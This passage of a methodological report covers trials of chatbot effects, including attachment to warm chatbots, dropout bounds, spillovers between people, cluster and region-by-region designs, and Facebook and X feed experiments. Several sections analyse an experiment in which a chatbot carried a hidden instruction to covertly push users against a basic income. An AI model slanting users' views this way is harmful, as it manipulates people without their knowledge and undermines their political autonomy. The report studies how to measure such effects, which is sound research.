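| How engaging the model was | 11 points (first session of the four-week group) | 4 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 points, not detectable (a month later) | 5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 0.9 points, not detectable (a month later) | 4.9 points |

A one-session trial would have shown that people enjoy a warm chatbot but missed its effect on what they want and believe later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or four weeks, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But within each group, they randomly assigned people to warm or cold versions.

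People with warm versions were also sadder that the week's conversations were over, by 6.0 points on average. This sadness grew by 1.9 points a week across all versions, but most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it would be a mistake to project the weekly rate over a year of use.

Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of dependence by sorting people into four profiles, based on whether they came to like the chatbot more or less over time and whether they would miss it more or less. The worrying profile, people who liked it less but would miss it more, contained 23% of participants. That share alone is weak evidence, because random changes in the ratings would put about a quarter of people in each profile if rises and falls were equally common. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm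 version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into the worrying profile. When warm versions were combined with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

Attachment did not measurably damage people's mental health over four weeks. Emotional health differed by 0.00 SD between people who used the warm and cold versions, and the 95% interval (−0.05 to 0.05) fell within a margin of 0.10 SD in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 SD). But the emotional-topics group did no worse than people who had only one session, so the political conversations may have helped, rather than the emotional ones doing harm.

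Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, set to half the maximum strength, and weaker with the warmest version. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over half as warm as that moderate version. A developer who tested only the mildest and most extreme versions could miss the one people get most attached to.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and depended on the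 chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels of all three.

Those links do not establish that long use caused the harm. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, averaging from 1 to 28 minutes a day, and some may have used it more because they were having a bad month. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this.

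The randomized results are also hard to interpret. After adjusting for time spent, people with a voice version were less dependent than people with text. But the engaging voice increased use to 6.2 minutes a day, from 4.4 with text, and the adjustment removes any harm the voice did by keeping people talking. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial could have missed dependence that developed in the first few days.

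*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people through five days of conversations about their relationships. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, one had a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and one knew nothing about them. People felt 0.15 points (0.19 SD) closer to the chatbot with each session, with no detectable difference between the three versions.

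This is only partly reassuring about memory. The estimated extra growth in closeness from memory was 0.03 points per session with a standard error of 0.03, so the upper confidence bound is 0.08 points, about half as much again as the growth that happened anyway. Nobody randomized the number of sessions, so some of the growth that happened anyway could come from getting used to the task or the questions.

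Running the experiment for five days instead of one changed one of its conclusions. After the first session, people whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers were less inclined to take its advice than people whose chatbot had no information about them, by 0.39 points. This gap narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, to roughly half its original size by the fifth. A developer who stopped after one day would have concluded that personal information makes a chatbot less influential, and would not have seen that people were getting over their initial reluctance.

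### When people drop out

A longer trial gives effects more time to appear but also gives participants more time to leave. In the basic-income experiment, 19% of people in each arm did not answer the final survey. Suppose each arm had 100 people and 81 answered. Of those who answered, 41 in the covert arm and 40 in the comparison arm would vote the way the chatbot argued. If all 19 people missing from the covert arm would also vote that way, and none of those missing from the comparison arm would, the true difference is 60 − 40 = 20 points. In the opposite case, it is 41 − 59 = −18 points.

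These worst-case limits are 38 points apart, and no larger sample can bring them closer together. The distance is always twice the share missing when both arms lose the same share:

| Study | Time to the last measurement | Share missing | Distance between worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues (*Tailored to you*) | 5 days | 10% | 20 points |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 9% | 18 points |
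| Lin and colleagues | Over a month | 16% | 32 points |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | 19% | 38 points |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | 63% | 126 points |

The last row shows a hypothetical trial that loses participants as fast as *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did, a survey of people who use Character.AI's companion chatbots. Of its 1,182 participants, only 439 answered again after about a year, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots at all. The survey had no experimental arms to compare.

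In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, almost exactly the same share of people answered in every arm. That helps only if the hidden instruction did not change who answered. It might have driven away some people who noticed the bias and kept an equal number who enjoyed the argument. The response rates would then match, but the people who answered would no longer be comparable across arms. Researchers can rule this out if they assume that the instruction could affect people's willingness to answer in only one direction, because equal rates would then mean that it affected nobody's willingness. Velez and colleagues also compared the people who answered in each arm on 20 characteristics from before the experiment. They found no sign of a difference, but the arms could still differ in ways they did not measure.

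Even then, the result holds only for people who answer surveys. To extend it to the 19% who left, a developer has to assume that the chatbot affected them about as much as it affected those who stayed. If it had moved them as far as one overt conversation moved the others, the average effect would have been 0.81 × 0.034 + 0.19 × 0.36 ≈ 0.096 SD, almost three times the published figure. This is improbable, since many of them had probably stopped using the chatbot, but the survey data don't rule it out.

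The cautious assumption about people who drop out depends on the claim. Lin and colleagues wanted to show that persuasion lasts, so they checked their result by assuming that it had worn off completely in the 16% who did not return. This lowered their estimate of how much of the effect remained from about a third to a quarter. A developer who wants to show that persuasion fades should instead assume that the missing people kept the whole effect, which in this study would raise the estimate to about 45%.

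Researchers can narrow the worst-case limits by trying harder to reach a random sample of the people who left. In the basic-income experiment, 594 people did not answer. Researchers could pick 100 of them at random and offer them more money, telephone them or visit them. If 80 of the 100 answered, they could stand in for 80% of everyone missing, and the share of participants still unaccounted for would fall from 19% to about 4%. The limits would then be about 8 percentage points apart, plus some extra sampling error because 80 people is a small group.

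## When participants influence one another

A person persuaded by a chatbot to oppose a basic income may repeat the chatbot's arguments to people who never used it. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, and they call the effect on the second person a spillover. Spillovers are part of a system's effect once a company releases it to everyone, but a trial that compares individuals misses most of them.

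### Why the comparison misses them

Suppose that a person's support for a policy, measured in SD, follows the formula

outcome = a + d × (own assignment) + s × (share of contacts assigned),

where "own assignment" is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for everyone else. Let d be 0.03, close to the covert effect on views about basic income, and let s be 0.10, an invented figure.

If researchers give the chatbot to a random half of a community, about half of each person's contacts will have it, whichever arm the person is in. The average is then a + 0.03 + 0.05 with the chatbot and a + 0.05 without it, so the researchers measure an effect of 0.03. If the company later gives the chatbot to everyone, all of each person's contacts will have it too, and the average will be 0.13 higher than when nobody had it. With a safety margin of 0.10 SD, the chatbot would pass a large enough trial but exceed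 the margin after release.

The same thing happens when participants are strangers drawn from a large population. Velez and colleagues got one final answer for every 1,900 voters they invited. At that rate, a participant with ten close friends would have had about a 1 in 190 chance that one of them was also in the trial, even if all ten had been invited. Almost no participant had a friend with the hidden instruction, so the spillover term was close to zero in every arm.

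Spillovers can also make a trial overstate an effect. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of job training that creates no new jobs. Trained people get jobs that others would have had, so comparing trained and untrained people makes the programme look useful although total employment stays the same. With a chatbot, s would be negative if users who noticed its bias warned their friends. People in the covert arm did find the assistant more biased than other participants did.

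### How much people pass on

The best measurements of this influence come from campaigns to get people to vote. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) studied households with two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, an appeal to recycle. Nickerson compared how often the other person voted after each appeal. The placebo was necessary because people who answer the door may differ from people who don't, and so may the people they live with. In both experiments, 60% of the effect on the person who answered passed to the other person.

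So if the appeal raised turnout by 10 points among the people who heard it, it raised turnout by 6 points among the people they lived with. Researchers who used those other residents as the comparison group would have measured an effect of only 4 points.

Influence may not spread much beyond the household. In *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, Dahlgaard et al. cite a 2012 experiment by Sinclair and colleagues in which the effect of mailings spread within households but not detectably between them.

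A much larger experiment, run with Facebook on the day of the 2010 American congressional elections, did find an effect on friends (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who said they had voted. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

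Bond and colleagues looked for spillovers by comparing the friends of people who had seen the pictures with the friends of people who had seen no message. They defined close friends as pairs who interacted on the site more than 80% of pairs did, which gave the average user about ten. Each close friend who saw the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points, or about 1.8 points for all close friends together. They estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends. Other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on voting.

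Comparing the arms could not have revealed those 280,000 votes. Since 98% of users had seen the message with pictures, nearly all the friends of people in the comparison group had seen it too. That group's turnout already included most of the 1.8 points, so subtracting it left only the direct effect.

The estimate for friends is imprecise. Chance alone would have produced anything from −0.18 to 0.17 points per close friend, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.40. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found that the message increased voting.

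We can use these ratios to roughly check the basic-income result. The upper confidence bound on the covert effect was 0.064 SD, so with a margin of 0.10 SD the chatbot passes only if spillovers add less than 56% to the direct effect. If everyone lived with one other user and passed on 60% of the effect, as in Nickerson's households, the bound would be 0.064 × 1.6 ≈ 0.102 SD and the chatbot would narrowly fail. With the Facebook ratio, in which effects on friends added 4.6 times the direct effect, the bound would be about 0.36 SD, as large as the effect of one overt conversation.

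Both ratios are probably too high for a hidden remark. People vote together and remind each other to vote, and the Facebook message worked only when it showed friends' faces. A sentence against basic income in a private conversation about car insurance gives the user little to pass on. But nobody has measured the ratio for such remarks, and a developer who relies on a trial of individuals is assuming that it is small.

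### What people repeat after talking to a chatbot

A developer might try to infer the spillover from the direct effect, on the theory that people who hardly change their minds will have little to tell others. The social media posts in the fourth experiment of Costello and colleagues are evidence against this. Arguments for and against a conspiracy theory moved belief by similar amounts with most models, but had very different effects on what people said they would post:

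| What the chatbot was told to argue | Change in share who would post in favour of the theory | Change in share who would post against it |
|---|---|---|
| Against the theory (all four models) | −23.9 points | +22.2 points |
| For the theory (Claude Opus 4.6) | +8.8 points (p = 0.057) | −5.5 points |
| For the theory (Grok 4) | +8.5 points (p = 0.061) | No detectable decrease |

The difference remained among people whose belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Some of them became less willing to spread a theory they believed as much as before, perhaps because sharing a falsehood can damage a person's reputation. A chatbot can therefore change what people tell others without changing their beliefs, and a trial that measures only beliefs would miss this first step in its influence on other people.

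In this case the difference favours the truth, since nearly all the theories were false. But the experiment measured only half of a spillover, because for ethical reasons nobody published the posts, and so it could not test how they would have affected readers.

### Assigning whole groups

The usual remedy is cluster randomization. Researchers assign everyone in a household, workplace or town to the same arm, so that people with the chatbot mostly talk to others who have it.

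Suppose 60% of each person's contacts belong to the same cluster, and researchers give the chatbot to half of the clusters. In a cluster with the chatbot, all the inside contacts have it and so do half of the outside ones, which makes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of contacts. In the other clusters the share is 20%. The difference between the arms is now

0.03 + 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.09 SD.

The cluster trial would measure 0.09 SD, which is three times what the trial of individuals would measure but still short of 0.13, because 40% of contacts cross the cluster boundary. With a margin of 0.10 SD, a chatbot could pass even a large cluster trial and still exceed the margin after release. Researchers who knew that 60% of contacts stay within a cluster, and had measured the direct effect separately, could calculate that s is (0.09 − 0.03)/0.6 = 0.10 and correct for the missing 0.04.

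Clusters cost precision. People in the same town read the same local news and tend to have similar incomes, so a second person from that town adds less information than a person from somewhere else. If a cluster has m people, and the outcomes of two people in it have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many participants as a trial of individuals. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. A yes/no vote with a margin of 1 point needed about 29,000 individuals. With plausible but invented correlations, clusters would raise that number as follows:

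| Cluster | People per cluster | Correlation | Design effect | Participants needed | Clusters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1 | 29,000 | – |
| Couples | 2 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| Workplaces | 50 | 0.05 | 3.45 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Towns | 1,000 | 0.01 | 11 | 319,000 | 319 |

Questioning more people in each town soon adds little information. If the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same town is 0.01, a town never provides more information than 100 unrelated people would, no matter how many residents take part. Larger clusters contain more of each participant's contacts but provide less information per participant.

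Recruitment is an even greater obstacle. A cluster trial needs most of a person's friends or colleagues to use the same chatbot, and an e-mail invitation will never achieve that if only one voter in 1,900 follows through. A company that sells its chatbot to whole firms or schools could run such a trial more easily by assigning different versions to different customers.

Small groups of strangers are simpler to study. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two trials in which people, mostly in groups of five, discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI. The researchers assigned whole groups to discuss either with or without a bot that brought up arguments nobody had mentioned. The groups had no contact with each other, so the bot could not influence the groups without one. But the trials provide little evidence about how an argument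 spreads among friends, because the groups existed for only ten minutes.

### Varying the share of users

A plain cluster trial measures a treatment's total effect but cannot show how much of it came from other people. A two-stage design separates the effect of a person's own treatment from the effect of other people's treatment. Researchers first randomly choose what share of each cluster will get the treatment, then randomly choose which people in the cluster get it. Hudgens and Halloran worked out the theory in 2008. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains why such designs suit vaccines, which also protect people who have not received them.

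Suppose a third of the clusters in the example have no chatbot, a third give it to half of their people, and a third give it to everyone. Compared with people in the clusters without it, the effects would be:

| Share of the cluster with the chatbot | Effect on people who have it | Effect on people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 100% | 0.09 SD | – |

In the half-treated clusters, the people without the chatbot have moved by 0.03 SD only because other people influenced them. The difference between them and the chatbot users in the same clusters is the direct effect, which is also 0.03 SD.

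This design assumes that influence stays inside clusters and that only the share of users matters, not who they are. The second assumption would fail if one of the users edited the local newspaper. The design also needs 1.5 times as many participants as a plain cluster trial to compare treating everyone with treating no one, because the half-treated clusters contribute nothing to that comparison. Baird and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off, in which learning about spillovers makes the estimate of the average effect less precise.

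Two-stage trials are rare, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes one in Honduras, where researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to receive a maternal and child health programme, then chose those households at random.

Varying the share matters because the effect may not grow in a straight line, as the formula assumes. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 players describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, players wrote a sentence, saw the sentence of a randomly chosen partner, and earned more the more alike the two were. Some players were AI agents, and the human players knew only that this was possible. At the end, the researchers measured how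 similar the descriptions in each group had become:

| Share of AI players | Similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few AI players seemed to help the group agree, and the group settled on the human players' wording. With more AI players, agreement fell. When AI players made up 75% of the group, agreement rose again, but the group settled on the AI players' wording. Groups that used the human players' wording described the shape as a sitting rabbit, while those that used the AI players' wording listed triangles and squares. People in the 75% group said they agreed less with the wording they had adopted. No single exchange in the game was manipulative, and the researchers argue that the pattern could hardly have been predicted from experiments on individual exchanges.

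The evidence that agreement falls and rises again is weak, because the researchers ran only one group for each share of AI players. The 24 players in a group influenced one another for 40 rounds, so for this question they count as little more than one observation. A different group with 33.3% AI players might have agreed easily. Researchers would have to repeat each condition with many groups to establish the pattern.

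### When contacts cross every boundary

Friendships do not divide neatly into clusters. If researchers know who is connected to whom, they can work with the network directly. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, do this with an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people by how the treatment could have reached them. A simple mapping has four categories:

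- the person and at least one friend have the chatbot,
- only the person has it,
- only a friend has it, or
- neither has it.

People with many friends are more likely to be in a category with a treated friend, so a direct comparison of the categories would partly compare people who have many friends with people who have few. Because the researchers assigned the treatment at random, they can calculate each person's chance of being in each category and give more weight to people who were unlikely to be in theirs. Aronow and Samii applied this method to an anti-conflict programme in American schools, where both the participating schools and the participating students within them were chosen at random.

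The estimates are correct only if the mapping is correct. The four categories ignore friends of friends, for example, but Bond and colleagues found that their message led to about a million extra clicks on an "I Voted" button among the close friends of users' close friends. Researchers cannot avoid the problem by allowing for every possible path of influence, because then each person's situation is unique and there are no comparable people to average over.

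The categories may also omit the one a regulator cares about. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) makes this general point using a linear model like the one above, with extra terms for more distant contacts. Researchers who measure the effect of having one friend with a chatbot cannot tell what happens when all of a person's friends have it, unless they assume how the effects add up.

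Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013), in *Graph Cluster Randomization*, seek to estimate the effect of giving a new feature to everyone compared with giving it to nobody. They look for people who are in the same arm as all their contacts, because those people are treated as they would be if everyone, or nobody, had the feature. If researchers flip a coin for each individual, the chance that someone with ten contacts gets the feature along with all ten is (1/2)¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. The researchers therefore use an algorithm to divide the network into clusters of closely connected people and flip one coin per cluster. If the person and their ten contacts fall into three clusters, the chance rises to (1/2)³, or 1 in 8.

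In the running example, comparing fully surrounded people would give the correct 0.13. This comparison assumes that influence stops at direct contacts, and it is biased if influence spreads further. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) found in simulations that clustering and a suitable analysis greatly reduce the bias from interference, but they may not remove it entirely.

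Facebook, where several of these researchers worked, has a record of its users' friendships. A chatbot company usually doesn't, and most of the conversations in which participants influence one another may take place at home or at work. The company could instead use shared family or workplace accounts, which would cover some of people's closest contacts.

### One system and millions of users

All these designs deal with people who pass on what a system told them. A popular chatbot can also tell millions of people the same thing without any contact between them.

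Suppose a thousand newspapers each shift their own readers' views on some question by 1 point, in independent directions. The shifts mostly cancel, and the national average typically moves by about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03 points. If all those readers instead use one chatbot that shifts their views by 1 point, the national average moves by 1 point. Trials of a single newspaper and of the chatbot would correctly find effects of the same size, but they would not measure the danger that comes from the chatbot pushing so many people in the same direction.

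Advice that helps each person can still be bad for the group. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof that this can happen when people rely on the same algorithm. It builds a similar model for writing, in which a shared assistant makes each person's writing easier to read but also makes different people's writing more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the same process narrows thought, because a few companies' models are biased toward common ideas and their users absorb those ideas.

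The evidence for narrower thinking is weaker than the evidence for more uniform wording. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code that people submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle. The wording of the code has become more similar, but Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems have converged.

An ordinary trial can measure part of this by checking whether two random users of a chatbot agree with each other more often than two random people in the comparison group. But it cannot measure how a society responds when everyone shifts at once. If support for a basic income fell by a few points across the country, parties might drop it from their programmes and newspapers might stop discussing it, which would change the views of people who had never used the chatbot.

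In the formula, this response is one more term:

g × (share of the whole society that uses the system).

At any moment, this share is the same for everyone in the trial, so the term has the same value in both arms and cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. Clusters, two-stage designs and network maps do not help, because they all compare people who live in the same society.

The response could also work against the system. After release, millions of people could notice a slant that only a few participants notice in a trial, and one journalist could warn the public. In that case g would be negative, and the trial would overstate the harm.

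### Releasing a system region by region

A company could come closer to testing its system on a whole society by releasing it region by region, in random order, and comparing the regions that have it with those still waiting. If 90% of people's contacts live in their own region, the comparison captures 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.12 of the 0.13 in the example. It also includes the response of local newspapers and politicians, which smaller clusters would miss.

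The main statistical problem is the small number of regions. Suppose a company releases a system in 25 American states and holds it back in the other 25. If changes in average support vary between states for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error is 3 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.85 points, and the upper confidence bound lies 1.4 points above the estimate. The system could then meet a margin of 1 point only if the estimate were below about −0.4 points, and more interviews within each state would not fix this. If researchers could use earlier surveys to reduce the unexplained variation to 1 point, the standard error would fall to 0.28 points, and a harmless system would probably pass.

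Regions also share national media, national parties and the internet. A change in any of these reaches the waiting regions too, so it cancels out of the comparison. The last term of the formula grows as more of the country gets the system, so researchers could track how opinion in the waiting regions moves over that period. But everything else in the news also affects opinion during that period, and with only one country they cannot separate the two effects. Other countries could serve as a comparison, but there are few of them, and they differ in many ways besides their chatbots.

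The comparison also ends when the last region gets the system, so a release staggered over six months will not show an effect that takes five years to develop. A longer delay would deprive the waiting regions of any benefits the system has, and it would be hard to enforce because people there could use the system while travelling or through a connection that hides their location.

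## What experiments on social media platforms teach

Social media companies experimented on their users long before chatbots became popular. They control each user's feed, the stream of posts on the home page, so they can randomly assign people different feeds and compare what they then write, believe or do. These experiments are the nearest precedent for testing a chatbot that millions of people already use.

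### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) were testing whether emotions spread through text alone. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Facebook left out each targeted post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user, whenever the feed loaded. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the participants' own posts.

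People who saw fewer positive posts used about 1 fewer positive word per 1,000 words and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive ones. Word counts measure mood only indirectly, because someone who sees less good news from friends may write fewer congratulations without feeling any worse.

The largest of these effects was 0.02 SD. With about 155,000 people per group, the upper confidence bound is roughly 0.026 SD, so Facebook's change would easily have passed a safety margin of 0.10 SD. Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect of 0.001 SD would matter at Facebook's scale, because it would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. (They give 0.001 SD as their smallest effect, but the test statistic they report for it implies about 0.01 SD.)

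The dispute that followed was about consent. The researchers had written that users consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the three worked or studied, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, agreed that a private company had no obligation to follow the federal consent rules, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

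The participants did not know about the experiment, so they could not distort the results by being wary or polite. A chatbot company could gain the same advantage by testing its product in secret, but it would risk the same dispute.

### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with outside academics on experiments with people who had agreed to take part. In one experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political attitudes had not detectably changed.

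Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly see posts from their own political side. For three months, Facebook showed about half of 23,377 users fewer posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Such posts made up 36% of their feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers say they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction.

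The 0.12 SD is slightly more than the largest effect that the data allowed on any of the eight measures, and nobody had set it as a margin beforehand. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. This outcome would have failed a test with a margin of 0.10 SD. Surprisingly, people who saw fewer like-minded posts judged the candidates slightly more along ideological lines, though this may be chance.

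A large sample does not guarantee a precise estimate. Those bounds are further apart than the limits of the interval for the covert effect on views about basic income, which came from an experiment with a ninth as many respondents. One likely reason is that Nyhan and colleagues weighted the answers to represent all Facebook users, which usually reduces precision. Velez and colleagues gained precision by adjusting for six earlier answers on the same subject.

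Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to stop using the platforms temporarily. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The others received $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that everyone had some experience of leaving.

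Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD on polarization over political issues and on belief in the election's legitimacy. Leaving also seemed to make people feel slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025) found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among those who left Facebook.

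Two other results show how much the choice of margin matters:

- Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one, by 0.031 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.062). Allcott and colleagues describe this as close to zero. But they also cite an estimate that the gap has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the reduction would undo about a year and a half of growth.
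- Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by an estimated 1.16 percentage points. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes, so the researchers say only that there may have been an effect. In an equivalence test with a margin of 1 point, the estimate alone would have exceeded the margin.

### What the null results leave open

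When the first results appeared, Meta's Nick Clegg said they added to the evidence that the company's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Michael Wagner, a professor and the project's appointed independent observer, disagreed. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers show.

Experiments that change some users' feeds can miss a platform's effects on society as a whole. Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of about one in 20,000 of the roughly 231 million American adults who used Facebook each month in 2020. The participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, so the comparison misses most of the kind of influence between friends that Bond and colleagues found in their Facebook voting experiment. It also misses any effect Facebook had on politicians or newspapers. Allcott and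 colleagues acknowledge that closing the platforms for everyone could have effects that their experiment cannot measure.

The experiments were also short compared with the years people had already spent on the platforms. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, said in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. The experiments may have been too short, the platforms may have been around for too long, or people may have had too many other sources of information.

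A treatment can also be too weak to test what people care about. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from the same project, in which Meta removed posts by sources that had repeatedly published falsehoods. The experiment lasted three months and included nearly 16,000 people. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70% in the treated half, but none of ten outcomes changed on either platform. The misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this meant removing about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

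Exposure to untrustworthy sources was also very uneven. They supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social posts that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups. The experiment's estimates are less precise for heavy consumers of these sources.

Rizoiu also objects to the measure, because a source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. Researchers estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. A chatbot trial that counts manipulative replies with an automatic detector has the same weakness, because the detector is most likely to miss the subtle ones.

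### When the company changes the comparison

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment received Facebook's normal feed for only part of the experiment. Around the election on 3 November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the changes affected the comparison group for more than half of that time.

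Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period. The emergency changes were in force for 51 of the 91 days, so they would have lowered the algorithmic feed's average by 0.24 × 51/91 ≈ 13%. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the algorithmic feed contained 59.1, and without the changes it would have contained 59.1/0.87 ≈ 68. The gap would then have been about 32% instead of 41%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two figures come from different measures of untrustworthy content.

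In a reply quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues say their results compare the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time. They agree that readers should not apply the results to other periods, but maintain that their overall conclusions stand. They add that they had warned in the original paper that changes to the algorithm could affect the interpretation. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. According to Wagner, Meta had announced them publicly, but the research team did not discuss them much.

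The reply is correct that random assignment still makes the comparison a fair test of two feeds in autumn 2020. But Bagchi and colleagues are right that a reader would take "Facebook's algorithm" to mean the normal one. Their evidence is mostly about what people saw, and it does not show that attitudes would have changed if Meta had not changed the algorithm.

The same problem can arise in a chatbot trial whenever one arm uses a company's current product. The company may replace the model or edit its instructions during the trial, which would then compare the treatment with a mixture of two systems. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company could improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. The simplest protection is to freeze the version used in each arm until the trial ends. If a security flaw or other emergency forces a change, the company should record the date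 so that researchers can analyse the two periods separately.

### Turning an algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments of 2020 all took something away from people who already used the platforms. Nyhan and colleagues chose to show people fewer like-minded posts because showing more might have harmed them. They warn that adding such posts could have a larger effect than removing them.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter. In summer 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In the final sample of 4,965, about a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand. The table compares people who switched with people who had the same feed at the start and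 kept it:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall shift towards conservative positions | 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 SD, not detectable |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not detectable |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points, not detectable |
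| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points, not detectable |

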